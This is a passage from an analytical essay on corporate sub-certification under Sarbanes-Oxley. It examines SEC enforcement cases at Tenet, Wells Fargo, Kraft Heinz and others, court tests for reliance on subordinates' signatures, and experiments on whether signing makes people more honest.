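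Suppliers sometimes paid the company in advance for future business. If a supplier pays $3 million to win a three-year contract, accounting rules require the company to spread the saving over the three years. The SEC (2021) alleged that procurement staff had such contracts worded as if the payments were for purchases already made, so that the company could book the whole saving immediately. In 2017 a sugar supplier paid $2 million for a three-year extension, and the company recorded a $2 million saving that August even though the supplier was to get all the money back through higher prices. Between late 2015 and the end of 2018, about 59 deals of this general kind made the company's costs look roughly $50 million lower than they were.

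Hofmann signed a sub-certification that the procurement division's financial statements for the first three quarters of 2018 were accurate and complete. These forms were meant to confirm that the company had properly recorded every material transaction and agreement. Like the sub-certifications at Tenet and Wells Fargo, Hofmann's supported the officers' certificates to investors, but Kraft Heinz also relied on it when making its own statements to its outside auditors.

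The SEC said Hofmann "should have known" the accounting was wrong. In one 2018 deal, a supplier gave price cuts and other savings in return for a five-year contract, and kept the right to take back some of the money. Hofmann received a presentation explaining these terms, discussed the wording with the supplier's chief executive, and approved a contract that left out the link between the savings and the five-year contract. Before the merger, he emailed a superior about the need to agree on a "story" for the company's global controller.

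To an outsider, some of this sounds more like knowing misconduct than carelessness. The SEC did not explain why it alleged only negligence for the misstatements, but negligence is easier to prove, and an executive may be more willing to settle without being called a fraudster. Another of its charges fits awkwardly with negligence, because Section 13(b)(5), which forbids people to get round a company's accounting controls or falsify its books, applies only to those who do so knowingly. The SEC based that charge, and the ones about books and auditors, on the executive's approval of the supplier contracts and signing of the inaccurate sub-certification.

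The SEC (2021) also charged Eduardo Pelleissone, the former chief operating officer, who had pressed the procurement division to meet unrealistic targets despite many warning signs. As a member of the disclosure committee, he then approved the company's financial statements. The company and both men settled without admitting or denying the SEC's case.

### Where the blame landed

If sub-certifications shift blame down a company, the people who signed them should receive heavier penalties than the people above them. The table lists the SEC's penalties for each individual, with the most senior person in each company first. Repayments include interest.

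| Person and role | Penalty | Repayment of gains | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tenet** | | | |
| Dennis, certifying officer | $150,000 | None | None announced |
| Mackey, sub-certifier | $500,000 | $2,031,541 | Permanent, as officer or director |
| Mathiasen, sub-certifier | $240,000 | None | Five years, as officer or director |
| Sulzbach, sub-certifier | $120,000 | $1 | From practising before the SEC |
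| **Wells Fargo** | | | |
| Stumpf, certifying officer | $2,500,000 | None | None |
| Tolstedt, sub-certifier | $3,000,000 | $1,906,950 | Permanent, as officer or director |
| **Kraft Heinz** | | | |
| Pelleissone, disclosure committee member | $300,000 | $14,211 | None announced |
| Hofmann, sub-certifier | $100,000 | None | Five years, as officer or director |

Sulzbach's penalty comes from a later SEC order, and *Defendant Name*, an entry in NYU's database of enforcement actions, records her ban. Mathiasen also lost the right to practise before the SEC as an accountant. The companies paid much more: Tenet $10 million, Kraft Heinz $62 million and Wells Fargo $500 million.

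Every sub-certifier in the table received a ban, while the SEC announced none for the three people above them. A ban could matter more than a fine to an executive who hopes to work again. The fines followed no such pattern. Pelleissone paid three times as much as Hofmann, but Stumpf paid slightly less than Tolstedt.

Stumpf also lost far more than his SEC penalty. Wells Fargo's independent directors had him give up about $41 million in unvested shares, and the board later took back about $28 million more. Banking Exchange's *SEC Fines Ex-Wells Fargo CEO Stumpf $2.5m* reported a separate $17.5 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator. In 2023 the OCC fined Tolstedt $17 million, and she pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, an offense separate from her sub-certifications.

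Several certifying officers do not appear in the table. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC May Sue Tenet, 6 Former Execs* reported that Tenet's chief executive, Jeffrey Barbakow, was one of six former executives notified of a possible suit. His lawyer said there was no basis for one, and the SEC's 2007 complaint did not name him. Wells Fargo's chief financial officer received the same sub-certifications as Stumpf, but the SEC's November 2020 actions were against only Stumpf and Tolstedt. When it announced the Kraft Heinz case, the SEC charged neither of that company's certifying officers. Stumpf's order does not cover the first four of the nine reports that Tolstedt allegedly knew were misleading.

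Perhaps the signatures protected these people. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials try to avoid blame. One of his main examples is delegation, in which the person at the top arranges for somebody else to be responsible when things go wrong. A cascade can work like that. But Hood also recognises that blame may return to the person who delegated, and something like this happened to Stumpf.

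A simpler explanation for most of the pattern is that the SEC punished people according to what it thought they had known and done. Mackey designed the pricing strategy and Tolstedt ran the division with the false accounts, so one would expect them to fare worse than their chief executives even if they had never signed a sub-certification. The SEC did not say why it left the other certifying officers alone, and the evidence against them may have been thin. To isolate the effect of the signatures, one would want to compare two chief executives who had received similar warnings, only one of whom had collected sub-certifications, but these cases include no such pair.

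They also show little about managers like Kemp. All five sub-certifiers in the table were senior executives, and at Kraft Heinz the SEC charged nobody below Hofmann, although members of his staff had negotiated the deals. If the signatures shifted blame downward, they shifted it by only a level or two.

Wells Fargo is the plainest example of blame moving down, although it did not depend on sub-certifications. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank fired more than 5,300 employees for sales misconduct towards customers, but it rarely changed the targets and pressure behind the misconduct. Community Bank leaders told Stumpf that the culprits had acted on their own. Many of those employees had falsified records, so the firings may have been fair, but they also made it easier for senior managers to keep believing that the staff were the problem.

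These three cases were chosen because a sub-certification was false, so they cannot show how often cascades prevent harm. If a manager notes an exception in a sub-certification and the chief executive corrects the report, the SEC has nothing to sue over. The cases do show that a cascade can fail when its signers are senior, well informed and, if the SEC was right, unwilling to report what they know.

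Signatures may also change which records people keep. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that professionals who fear blame put more and more effort into managing the risk to themselves, partly by keeping records that would defend their decisions later. The Tenet committee's oral assurances, followed by matching signatures three weeks later, fit that description fairly well. The assurances and signatures provided a "foundation" for the certificates, but nobody raised the source of two-fifths of the company's earnings.

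Tenet's outside auditors are a more extreme example. *Ex-KPMG Auditors Settle Tenet Charges* (2006), in CFO magazine, described SEC charges that members of the audit team had later altered their working papers, adding comments and backdating documents. The team logged more than 500 hours changing more than 350 papers. The SEC said this created a false impression that the auditors had done the work properly, which goes well beyond the ordinary caution Power had in mind. But it does suggest how much effort people may put into a file that someone else might inspect.

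Sub-certifications can also become evidence against the people they were meant to protect. Tolstedt acknowledged that the certifying officers were relying on her, which helped the SEC argue that she knew how her statements would be used. Her sub-certifications were also dated, so in its order against Stumpf the SEC could compare their dates with the warnings he had already received. He accepted one on 5 August 2015, about two months after he learned of the regulator's concerns.

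## When may a chief executive rely on the signatures below?

The SEC faulted John Stumpf, Wells Fargo's chief executive, for relying on sub-certifications after he had received several warnings. Without those warnings, the signatures might have helped him. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't say when an officer may trust subordinates, so lawyers look for the answer in court cases, most of them brought by shareholders who lost money when a company's figures turned out to be wrong.

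### The red-flag test

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders who sue for fraud must set out particular facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter, meaning intent or severe recklessness. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation of the same facts. Few shareholders have seen the company's internal records when they file, so the certificates look very useful to them. They show that the chief executive vouched for a report that was wrong and said she had designed controls to keep herself informed.

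In *Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation*, Judge Alarcón (2006), writing for a federal appeals court, refused to let shareholders take this short cut. A pension fund had accused NDC Health of channel stuffing, which means pushing more goods onto resellers than they can sell in order to record revenue early. In about eighteen months, unpaid bills at the unit that sold software to doctors had grown from $200,000 to almost $11 million. In one quarter the company added $4.26 million to its allowance for bills that might never be paid, nearly seven times the average for the previous three quarters.

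Alarcón applied the red-flag test, under which a wrong certificate counts as evidence of scienter only if the officer had reason to know, or "should have suspected", that the report was wrong. He called NDC's numbers "somewhat alarming", but they didn't look untrue or misleading in themselves, and he found no red flags in the complaint.

The "should have suspected" test is much harder to meet than a negligence test, though it sounds like one. Under the definition Alarcón used, severe recklessness excludes even inexcusable negligence. It requires an extreme departure from ordinary care and a danger so obvious that the signer must have been aware of it. An officer can therefore miss a warning that a careful person would have caught and not be liable for fraud.

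How he applied the test is debatable, since unpaid bills that grow more than fiftyfold seem like something that should make a chief executive ask questions. The pension fund had also weakened its own case by appealing on a complaint written before NDC announced, in January 2005, that it would restate its accounts back to 2002. The judges therefore did not consider the restatement. *Garfield* is a good guide to the rule but is less helpful on what counts as a red flag.

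Other appeals courts followed. In Texas, shareholders sued Integrated Electrical Services, a contractor that had more than 40 subsidiaries and had restated two and a half years of results. In *Central Laborers' Pension Fund v. Integrated Electrical Services Inc*, Judge Clement (2007) called the *Garfield* reading "plausible". She gave the certificates no weight because the shareholders hadn't connected what the officers certified about controls to the errors discovered later.

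A year later the same court, the Fifth Circuit, applied the test outright to the Shaw Group, an engineering company. Its chief executive had allegedly boasted that "there is nothing in this company that I don't know". Chief Judge Jones (2008), in *Indiana Electrical Workers' Pension Trust Fund IBEW v. Shaw Group Inc*, held that neither the boast nor his position supported a strong inference that he knew of false accounting. He received monthly reports on the company's contracts, but the plaintiffs didn't allege that these contradicted what Shaw had told investors. Shaw never restated its accounts and the SEC dropped its inquiry, so there may have been no false accounting.

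The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted the same test in November 2008, according to SEC Actions' *Pleading Scienter In The Ninth Circuit*. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has since held that the certificates are statements of opinion, Jenkins (2023) reported in *Securities Litigation*.

No court in these cases based its ruling on a sub-certification. The officers won because the shareholders couldn't point to a convincing warning, and they would presumably have won without collecting any signatures from below. At this stage a court looks mainly at the complaint, the documents it refers to and public records. These don't normally include a company's internal forms. The forms become useful later, if the case goes on to the evidence or the SEC is deciding whether to charge an officer, because she can use them to explain why she wasn't suspicious.

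If the chief executive in the pumps example receives a clean form from every division and sees nothing odd in the accounts, she has a good defence to a fraud claim, and the forms strengthen it a little. If she has noticed that distributors are taking much longer to pay, the forms help her much less, because a court would want to know what she did about the unpaid bills. She acted on the warning if she asked the pumps division for the distributor's written confirmation, but if she only checked that Kemp had signed, she relied on the people whose figures were in doubt.

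A one-line summary saying that somebody has "resolved" a revenue query falls in between. For a $4 million sale in a large company, a court probably wouldn't call it a glaring irregularity. It would look worse if the same line appeared three quarters in a row.

### An officer who would rather not know

A test based on what the signer knew or suspected gives her some reason to avoid finding out. Shareholders made this point in a 2006 case against WatchGuard, whose officers had allegedly inflated revenue to earn bonuses. They argued that Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley to stop officers from using a "head-in-the-sand" defence. According to Zito, the district court partly agreed, saying the Act makes it somewhat more reasonable to infer that an officer who avoids finding out is being deliberately reckless. But the shareholders still had to state facts suggesting that the officer either knew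 what was happening or was deliberately reckless in not knowing. They hadn't, and the court dismissed the complaint.

So an officer may be ignorant of a problem as long as she did not deliberately avoid learning about it. That rule is hard to enforce, as the Integrated Electrical case shows. A former senior vice president claimed that the chief executive had said he did not want to know the details of a revenue problem, so that he would not be liable. If he said this, he was plainly choosing to remain ignorant. Clement gave the remark no weight because the complaint contained too little detail about the confidential witnesses behind this and similar claims, such as their responsibilities and when they had worked there. She did not say that such conduct would be acceptable if proved.

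Certificates have counted for more when shareholders had other evidence. In a case against Lattice Semiconductor, a judge in Oregon accepted them as part of the proof of scienter. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *S-Ox Not Revolutionizing Officer and Director Liability Yet* describes the ruling as consistent with *Watchguard*, because the Lattice shareholders cited several other facts suggesting the officers knew the company's disclosures were misleading.

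When staff in a cascade reduce exceptions to one-line summaries, they make it easier for the chief executive to plead ignorance. Most such filtering is probably just meant to save her time. But an email from her asking staff to keep the exceptions away from her would be close to what the *Watchguard* court had in mind.

### The boxing promoter who signed unread

Cedric Kushner ran a listed boxing promotion company with about a dozen employees and consultants. It had to file its 2002 annual report by 5:30 p.m. on 20 May 2003 or lose its place on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small companies' shares. At two that morning, the outside auditors told Kushner by phone that they hadn't finished. He accused them of trying to put him out of business, and they worked through the night.

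The company missed the deadline and filed at about 9:45 p.m., with Kushner's Section 302 certificate attached. The SEC (2004) alleged that the company had taken unsigned drafts of two audit firms' reports and forged the firms' electronic signatures on them. The accounts showed a cash deficit of about $4 million when the true balance was zero, and they misstated total assets by more than 100%.

According to the complaint, Kushner had not read the report or the certificate, had done nothing to check them, and relied on "nothing more than" the word of Steven Angel, a 27-year-old director who worked for the company as a consultant. The SEC said a chief executive has a duty to review the report and take reasonable steps to determine whether it is accurate. It charged Kushner with fraud and with breaking the certification rule. It did not bring the second charge against Stumpf sixteen years later.

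Lawyers took the case as a warning about reliance. In *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004), Ken Winer of the law firm Foley & Lardner concluded that a chief executive needs more than a senior officer's conclusory assurances, though he thought the SEC would probably have sued over conduct this bad anyway. Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, pointed out that the SEC could bring the same charge over much milder conduct.

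Kushner settled in November 2005 without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc., et al* (2005) reports a $60,000 penalty and a permanent ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The case against his finance chief, James DiLorenzo, who had also certified, continued until October 2007, when the SEC (2007) announced a $25,000 penalty and a three-year ban.

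Angel fought the case and won, and the facts that emerged were rather different from those in the complaint. Judge Griesa (2006), in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Cedric Kushner Promotions, Inc*, found that Angel had brought Kushner a draft and several blank signature pages that afternoon and had not claimed that the report was accurate. Both men stated that Kushner routinely signed such papers without reading them, on the understanding that the company would hold his signature until the auditors approved the final version, and the SEC produced no contrary evidence. Griesa concluded that Kushner had not relied on Angel and would have signed no matter what Angel told him.

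The case is therefore weaker authority on reliance than the early commentary suggested, and it may be more relevant to signing a blank page. No court ruled on Kushner's own conduct, but the auditors' repeated warnings that day would have been a serious problem for him no matter how many assurances he had collected from his staff.

Griesa's opinion is also useful to people lower down. At 6:46 p.m. on the day of the filing, one of the auditors emailed Angel and DiLorenzo that his firm could not authorise the filing. Angel, who had gone home after working since 2 a.m., phoned DiLorenzo, who told him that the email "wasn't an issue" because he had been in regular contact with the auditor and believed the company had permission. Griesa held that asking DiLorenzo and believing his answer could "by no means be termed reckless".

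Kemp did much the same when she rang the sales manager about the returns arrangement, and the ruling would probably help her against a charge of fraud. But Angel had nothing to do with preparing the figures, and his superior, DiLorenzo, was handling the matter. Kemp's own office booked the sale, and the sales manager had an obvious reason to deny the side agreement, so a court could easily expect more of her than one phone call.

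### The chief executive who blamed his finance chiefs

Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. CNN/Money (2005) put the accounting fraud there at $2.7 billion and reported that five former chief financial officers testified against him. At least 15 people, including all five, had pleaded guilty to fraud-related charges. Prosecutors also played secret recordings of his conversations.

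Scrushy's lawyers didn't deny the fraud, but argued that the finance chiefs had run it and hidden it from him. Fox News' *HealthSouth Founder Scrushy Acquitted on All Counts* described their account, in which a group that called itself "the family", led by finance chief Bill Owens, had inflated the results. The defence said the subordinates had pushed up the share price to get rich, then testified against Scrushy to save themselves once the plot came out (American Medical News, 2005).

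The jury seemed deadlocked for weeks. The judge replaced a sick juror and told the jury to start again, and on 28 June 2005 it acquitted HealthSouth's former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of all 36 charges. Earlier that year another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, who had also said he knew nothing of his subordinates' fraud. A lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the "I didn't know" defence was "still alive and well".

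Scrushy's acquittal showed that a chief executive could still defend himself against criminal charges by arguing that his subordinates had deceived him. It doesn't mean the jurors were sure that he had been deceived, because prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Scrushy did much worse in civil court, where the other side generally has to show only that its version is more likely than not.

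In April 2007 he settled the SEC's civil fraud case for $81 million without acknowledging wrongdoing, and the SEC (2007) announced that he was permanently barred from serving as an officer or director of a public company. According to The Spokesman-Review, $77.5 million of the total was gains that the government attributed to the scheme, and $3.5 million was a penalty. After credit for sums he had already paid or forfeited in other cases, he still owed $9.5 million.

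HealthSouth's shareholders had also sued Scrushy on the company's behalf in an Alabama court. In June 2009 a judge, sitting without a jury, found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay the company about $2.88 billion. It was the first such finding against him, according to ABA Journal's *Judge Orders Ex-HealthSouth Exec. to Pony Up $2.87B*. The D&O Diary's *The 3 Billion Man and Other Web Notes* (2009) explained that the judge set the damages at $3.115 billion and subtracted $239 million for judgments against other defendants. The Alabama Supreme Court affirmed the award in 2011 in an opinion by Justice Woodall.

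Scrushy argued that his finance chiefs had hidden the fraud from him. He didn't need sub-certifications to make that defence, but they might have helped. If a finance chief has signed a clean form every quarter and later swears that the chief executive knew everything, a defence lawyer can ask him whether he was lying then or is lying now. But the witness can answer that they both knew the form was false, and the jury has to decide whom to believe, because the form doesn't record what the two of them said in private.

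### Certificates that mention reliance

The Section 302 certificate contains the words "based on my knowledge" but doesn't specify how much of the officer's knowledge may come from other people. Two later rules address this more directly.

New York's cybersecurity regulation covers banks, insurers and other firms that the state's Department of Financial Services licenses. Under section 500.17(b), which the department rewrote in 2023, a firm must certify each April that it materially complied with the regulation during the previous year. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign. They must base the certificate on data and documents sufficient to determine and demonstrate compliance. These may include certifications and other documents from officers, employees or outside vendors. The firm must keep them for five years in case the department asks for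 them.

The regulation therefore allows sub-certifications as support, but the file as a whole must be good enough. Under the red-flag test, an honest chief executive with no reason for suspicion has a strong defence to securities fraud, but in New York her certificate can still be defective if the papers behind it don't demonstrate what she certified. A security manager's signed statement that "all systems require two-factor login" would be weak support. A list of the systems, with the date and result of each test, would be much better.

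New York also requires a firm that did not materially comply to file an acknowledgment instead of a certificate. In it, the firm must identify the requirements it missed and either give a date for fixing the failures or confirm that it has already fixed them. In effect, the senior signers can write their own exception, which the fixed wording of the Section 302 certificate doesn't allow.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The resulting order, which took effect in 2020, requires Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and every year that the company is complying with the order as a whole. They can personally face civil and criminal penalties for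 a false certificate.

The order also addresses reliance on other people's knowledge. In its data-security orders of that period, the Commission usually required a certificate to rest on the signer's personal knowledge or on that of subject-matter experts on whom the signer reasonably relies. A chief executive can therefore sign without having inspected the code. Whether the reliance is reasonable depends largely on whether the expert was in a position to know and whether anything had happened that should have made the signer doubt the answer. The shareholder cases raise much the same questions. A junior engineer's signature on a statement about the whole company would not be enough, because the engineer is not in a position to know. Tolstedt certainly was, but Stumpf's reliance on her would still fail because events should have made him doubt her answer.

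### Do sub-certifications protect the top signer?

Zito doubted in 2007 that subordinates' signatures would protect an officer after a restatement. He also noted that the forms were getting longer and more complicated every year, and wondered whether they were useful at all, especially when lawyers had worded them broadly. The courts' approach to scienter is another reason for doubt, though Zito did not put it this way. The forms don't protect an officer who saw red flags, and are hardly needed by one who saw none.

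That argument is strong, but it goes a little too far, because it isn't always clear whether an officer saw a red flag. Most disputes are about something ambiguous, such as a jump in unpaid bills that might mean fraud or a slow month. Suppose the chief executive asked about the jump, and the controller answered in writing that she had checked the ten largest accounts with the customers. Her answer gives the chief executive a real reason to have believed the innocent explanation.

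Zito himself conceded that sub-certifications also help a company show that it has the adequate controls Sarbanes-Oxley requires. An officer who has to defend the fourth paragraph of her Section 302 certificate, which covers controls, is in a better position if she can show that somebody asked the right people the right questions before she signed.

How much sub-certification helps the certifying officer depends on what is in the file. If the file contains Kemp's exception, the distributor's reply and the correction to the accounts, the officer can show that the process once caught an error, and so might reasonably have expected it to catch the next one. A file of forty clean forms shows only that forty people returned them, which is consistent both with excellent controls and with a company where nobody reads what they sign.

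Sub-certifications probably give a chief executive some protection, mostly against the accusation that she was reckless in believing her staff. They are much less useful against a restatement, or against a regulator who can show that she had other warnings. A specific answer to a question she had reason to ask protects her most, but she has to read the report closely enough to think of the question.

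## Does signing make managers more careful, more honest or more willing to speak up?

Kemp's form helps the chief executive if it led Kemp to do something she wouldn't otherwise have done, such as writing to the distributor or reporting the email. Nobody inside the company can tell whether it did, because nobody knows how she would have behaved without a form. An experiment can compare people who sign with people who don't, but researchers have run few experiments on anything close to sub-certification. Of the two closest, one tests whether signing for a decision changes the decision, and the other tests whether a boss's signature changes what a subordinate does about the boss's fraud.

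Carefulness, honesty and speaking up don't always go together. Kemp could recheck every invoice in her division and still leave out the email. She could honestly report everything she knows without checking anything. She could also be careful and honest about her own work but keep quiet about something the division's president had done.

### Signing for a failing project

Ang and Cheng (2016) asked 103 graduate business students to imagine managing a failing project. CPA Practice Advisor (2013), a trade publication that covered the research at an early stage, reported that the imaginary managers had extensively promoted their projects, which were unlikely to become profitable. Stopping the project would probably be good for the company but a personal setback for the manager. People in this position often keep spending, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

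In about half the cases, the student privately initialled a short form accepting responsibility for the decision. In the rest, the student just ticked a box. Students who continued the project had to decide again later.

| Share of students who | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Continued at the first decision | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Continued again, among those who had continued | 93.3% | 61.1% |
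| Continued both times, among everyone | about 44% | about 44% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two above it, and assumes that everyone who continued went on to make the second decision.

Signing seems to have helped a good deal at the first decision but done harm at the second. Ang and Cheng attribute the harm to self-justification. A student who had signed for the decision to continue had taken responsibility for it, so stopping would have meant admitting she had been wrong.

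That may be what happened, but there is a simpler explanation. More than half of the signers stopped at the first decision, probably including most of those who had doubts. That left the determined signers, which would explain why nearly all of them continued again. More of the doubters among the non-signers remained until the second decision, and many stopped then. By the end, about the same share of each group was still paying for the project. If this explanation is right, signing made doubtful people stop sooner and had no effect on determined ones. A company would still benefit by wasting less money.

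The groups at the second decision were also very small. The smallest whole numbers that produce the two percentages are 14 out of 15 signers and 11 out of 18 non-signers. If those were the real numbers, one more signer stopping would have been enough to make the difference statistically insignificant by the usual test. The drop at the first decision is based on more people, so it is better evidence that signing has an effect.

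In a follow-up experiment, Ang and Cheng introduced the possibility of an audit, and the benefit of signing disappeared. Perhaps the prospect of an audit makes everyone careful, so signing adds nothing. Or perhaps people who have signed and expect an audit think more about defending themselves and less about the project. Under the first explanation, sub-certifications would be harmless but redundant in a well-audited company, while under the second they could make decisions worse. Either would be a problem for companies that use sub-certifications, because other people may review what managers sign. Kemp's form goes to head office, and the outside auditors or the SEC may later ask to see it.

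### When accountability improves judgment

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to others. They concluded that it makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly special conditions. People need to know that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached their judgment than in what they decided.

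Under other conditions, accountability can fail to help or even do harm. When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards that view, which takes less effort than working out the answer. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments to defend themselves, as Ang and Cheng believe their signers did. Even when people do think harder, they can't fix every mistake that way. Kemp, for example, could not have found out about an oral promise just by thinking harder if nobody had mentioned it to her.

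A typical cascade meets some of these conditions. Kemp knows a form arrives every quarter, and the corporate controller who reads it is well informed and entitled to ask questions. But the $4 million sale was already in the books two weeks before her form came. She also knows head office wants a clean form, especially close to a filing deadline. And on most forms, the signer confirms a result, such as accurate records or working controls, without explaining how she knows.

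The last of these is easy to change. A form could ask, "How did you check the large sales booked in the final week, and what did you find?" If Kemp had only rung the sales manager, she would have to say so, and the reader could judge whether one phone call was enough. Lerner and Tetlock wrote three years before Sarbanes-Oxley, so this form applies their conclusions to something they didn't test.

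Asking how someone checked also matters because people can sign for checks they didn't do themselves. While researching how engineers look for mistakes in designs, Trevelyan and his colleagues discovered by accident that engineers who felt too busy were giving the checks to their most junior staff, often students earning pocket money (Trevelyan, 2016). The engineers then put their own initials on the documents. Anyone who later saw the initials would have assumed that an experienced engineer had checked the design.

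Trevelyan doesn't say how common this was, and some of the students may have been good checkers. But the story shows how people can respond to a signing requirement when the work behind it is tedious. The requirement did get the work checked, but by students instead of the engineers who were required to sign. Similarly, a division president with a long form and a busy week might well ask an assistant to fill it in.

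### Do people tell the truth more often after signing?

For several years, the best-known research on signatures and honesty was a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues. They reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the top, before entering any figures, than at the bottom. The idea was attractive because moving a signature box costs almost nothing, and governments tried it.

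The paper contained two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field study of 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The customers had to report their odometer readings on a form, and higher mileage could have raised their premiums. Those who signed at the top of the form appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom.

The result did not hold up. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies with 5,794 people, and signing first did not make people more honest in any of them. All five researchers behind the 2012 paper were on the team. In one study, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and reported the total in exchange for lottery tickets. Honest reports would have averaged 13. People who signed first reported an average of 14.76 and those who didn't reported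 14.48, so both groups cheated a little. In four other studies, people claimed money for solving anagrams, some of which had no solution. The last study repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect one-seventh as large as the original.

Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers differed by about 15,000 miles before the study began, which would be extraordinary if the insurer had assigned them at random. *Clusterfake*, a post on the behavioural science blog Data Colada, reports that the insurance data were fabricated, although the bloggers don't know for certain who did it. They also raise doubts about the data in the first laboratory experiment. The journal has retracted the original paper.

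The failed replications share authors with the retracted paper, so it matters who collected the new data. According to Many Co-Authors, a project in which researchers disclose where the data in their joint papers came from, Ariella Kristal collected the data for all six studies and has the complete raw files. Kristal did not co-author the 2012 paper. The replication team later found some reporting errors in its paper and asked the journal for a correction.

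These studies are strong evidence that moving the signature makes little difference, but a company wants to know whether signing is better than not signing at all. Kristal and colleagues made no claim about that, though they mentioned two experiments, one from the retracted paper and one of their own, that compared signing at the bottom with not signing. Neither found a difference. This comparison is closest to Kemp's situation, since she signs after the quarter's figures are in place, but two laboratory experiments are limited evidence.

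Dunaiev and Khadjavi (2021), in *Collective Honesty?*, compared a signature at the top with no signature. Student volunteers at the University of Kiel solved number puzzles for 50 cents a puzzle, put their answer sheets through a shredder, and took their pay from an envelope. The researchers had altered the shredder to cut only the edges of the paper, so they could see who had over-reported. Among people working alone, 9 of 23 over-reported without a signature and 2 of 20 with one; among teams of two, 7 of 21 did so without a signature and 1 of 21 with one.

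These students signed a declaration quite close to a sub-certification, stating that they had filled in the receipt truthfully and completely, to the best of their knowledge and belief. It is also encouraging that the signature worked for pairs, since people in teams often lie more than they do alone. But the numbers are so small that, with one more cheat among the signers, neither difference would have been statistically significant.

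In much larger studies, a written promise of honesty reduces dishonesty, though usually only slightly. Researchers often measure such effects in standard deviations, which describe how much people differ from one another, and conventionally call 0.2 small. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a reduction of 0.13 across seven preregistered studies. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, cite a review of 124 earlier results with an average of 0.27. The true figure may be as low as 0.14, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked.

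Zickfeld and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and reported their income, which the researchers taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Some participants made no promise, and each of the others made one of 21 versions of a promise. Six of the conditions are most relevant to the wording of a sub-certification.

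| Promise | Average share of income reported | People who misreported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, after acknowledging a responsibility to report honestly | 86.2% | 24.4% |
| The same, after acknowledging that the study forbids misreporting | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To give honest information when reporting income from the task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

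The promise that named the figure people were about to report worked best, better than the solemn version or the general one. This gives some experimental support to the lawyers' advice to ask managers about specific facts.

Taken together, the 21 promises improved honesty by only 0.09 standard deviations, and only ten clearly worked better than no promise. Retyping the promise had almost the same effect as ticking a box, which should reassure companies that collect sub-certifications through software. Promising just before reporting worked slightly better than promising before the task. No participants promised after reporting, so the experiment offers little evidence about managers who sign for entries they made weeks earlier.

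Honesty may also depend on who a lie would hurt. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2021), 130 students from a leading French business school each reported the roll of a computerised die to a partner. In one version, a successful lie earned the student an extra 30 cents and cost the partner €1.50. In the other, it earned each of them an extra €3. The researchers asked 63 of the students to sign a solemn oath to tell the truth. All 63 signed, although they were free to refuse.

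Without the oath, a third of the students told the lie that harmed their partner, and the oath cut this by 70%. The lie that benefited both was told by 79%, and the oath reduced this by only 14%, a drop that could easily be chance. Students gained ten times as much from the second lie, so it's hard to know whether they broke their oath because the lie seemed kind or because it paid better.

A false sub-certification helps the signer's colleagues for the moment but harms investors. If Kemp falsely signs a clean form, the sales manager keeps his bonus, the division meets its target, and head office files on time. She will never meet the investors it harms, which makes her lie easier to mistake for a harmless one.

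Clear language may make signing more effective. In an earlier experiment that Jacquemet and colleagues describe, the oath had little effect when the instructions avoided the word "lie". When the instructions called a false message a lie, the oath reduced harmful lies from about 36% to 17% and mutually beneficial ones from 60% to 37%. Sub-certification forms tend to use neutral language. A manager can tell herself that a doubtful sale doesn't make the records inaccurate "in all material respects", but she would find it harder to convince herself that a customer has no right to return the goods when he does.

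### Reporting a boss who has signed

Sub-certifiers are mostly senior, so the people who know about a problem often work for someone who signs. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, tested whether the superior's signature affects them. Participants considered a case in which an employee knows that a superior has committed fraud. In some versions the superior had signed a sub-certification denying any fraud, and in others the company had no such process. The researchers also varied whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its SEC reports.

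When the superior had signed, people felt less personally responsible for reporting the fraud and were less inclined to report it. The weaker sense of responsibility explained only part of the drop in willingness. Lowe and colleagues did not find that people were less willing to report after the filing, though they had expected this because they thought management would then be less interested in investigating.

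The result is worrying because the signature is supposed to have the opposite effect. Suppose a clerk in Kemp's office has seen the distributor's email and knows that Kemp has too. If nobody in the division signs anything, the clerk may feel that someone ought to tell head office. Once Kemp has signed a clean form, the clerk may think the sale is Kemp's problem because her name is on it.

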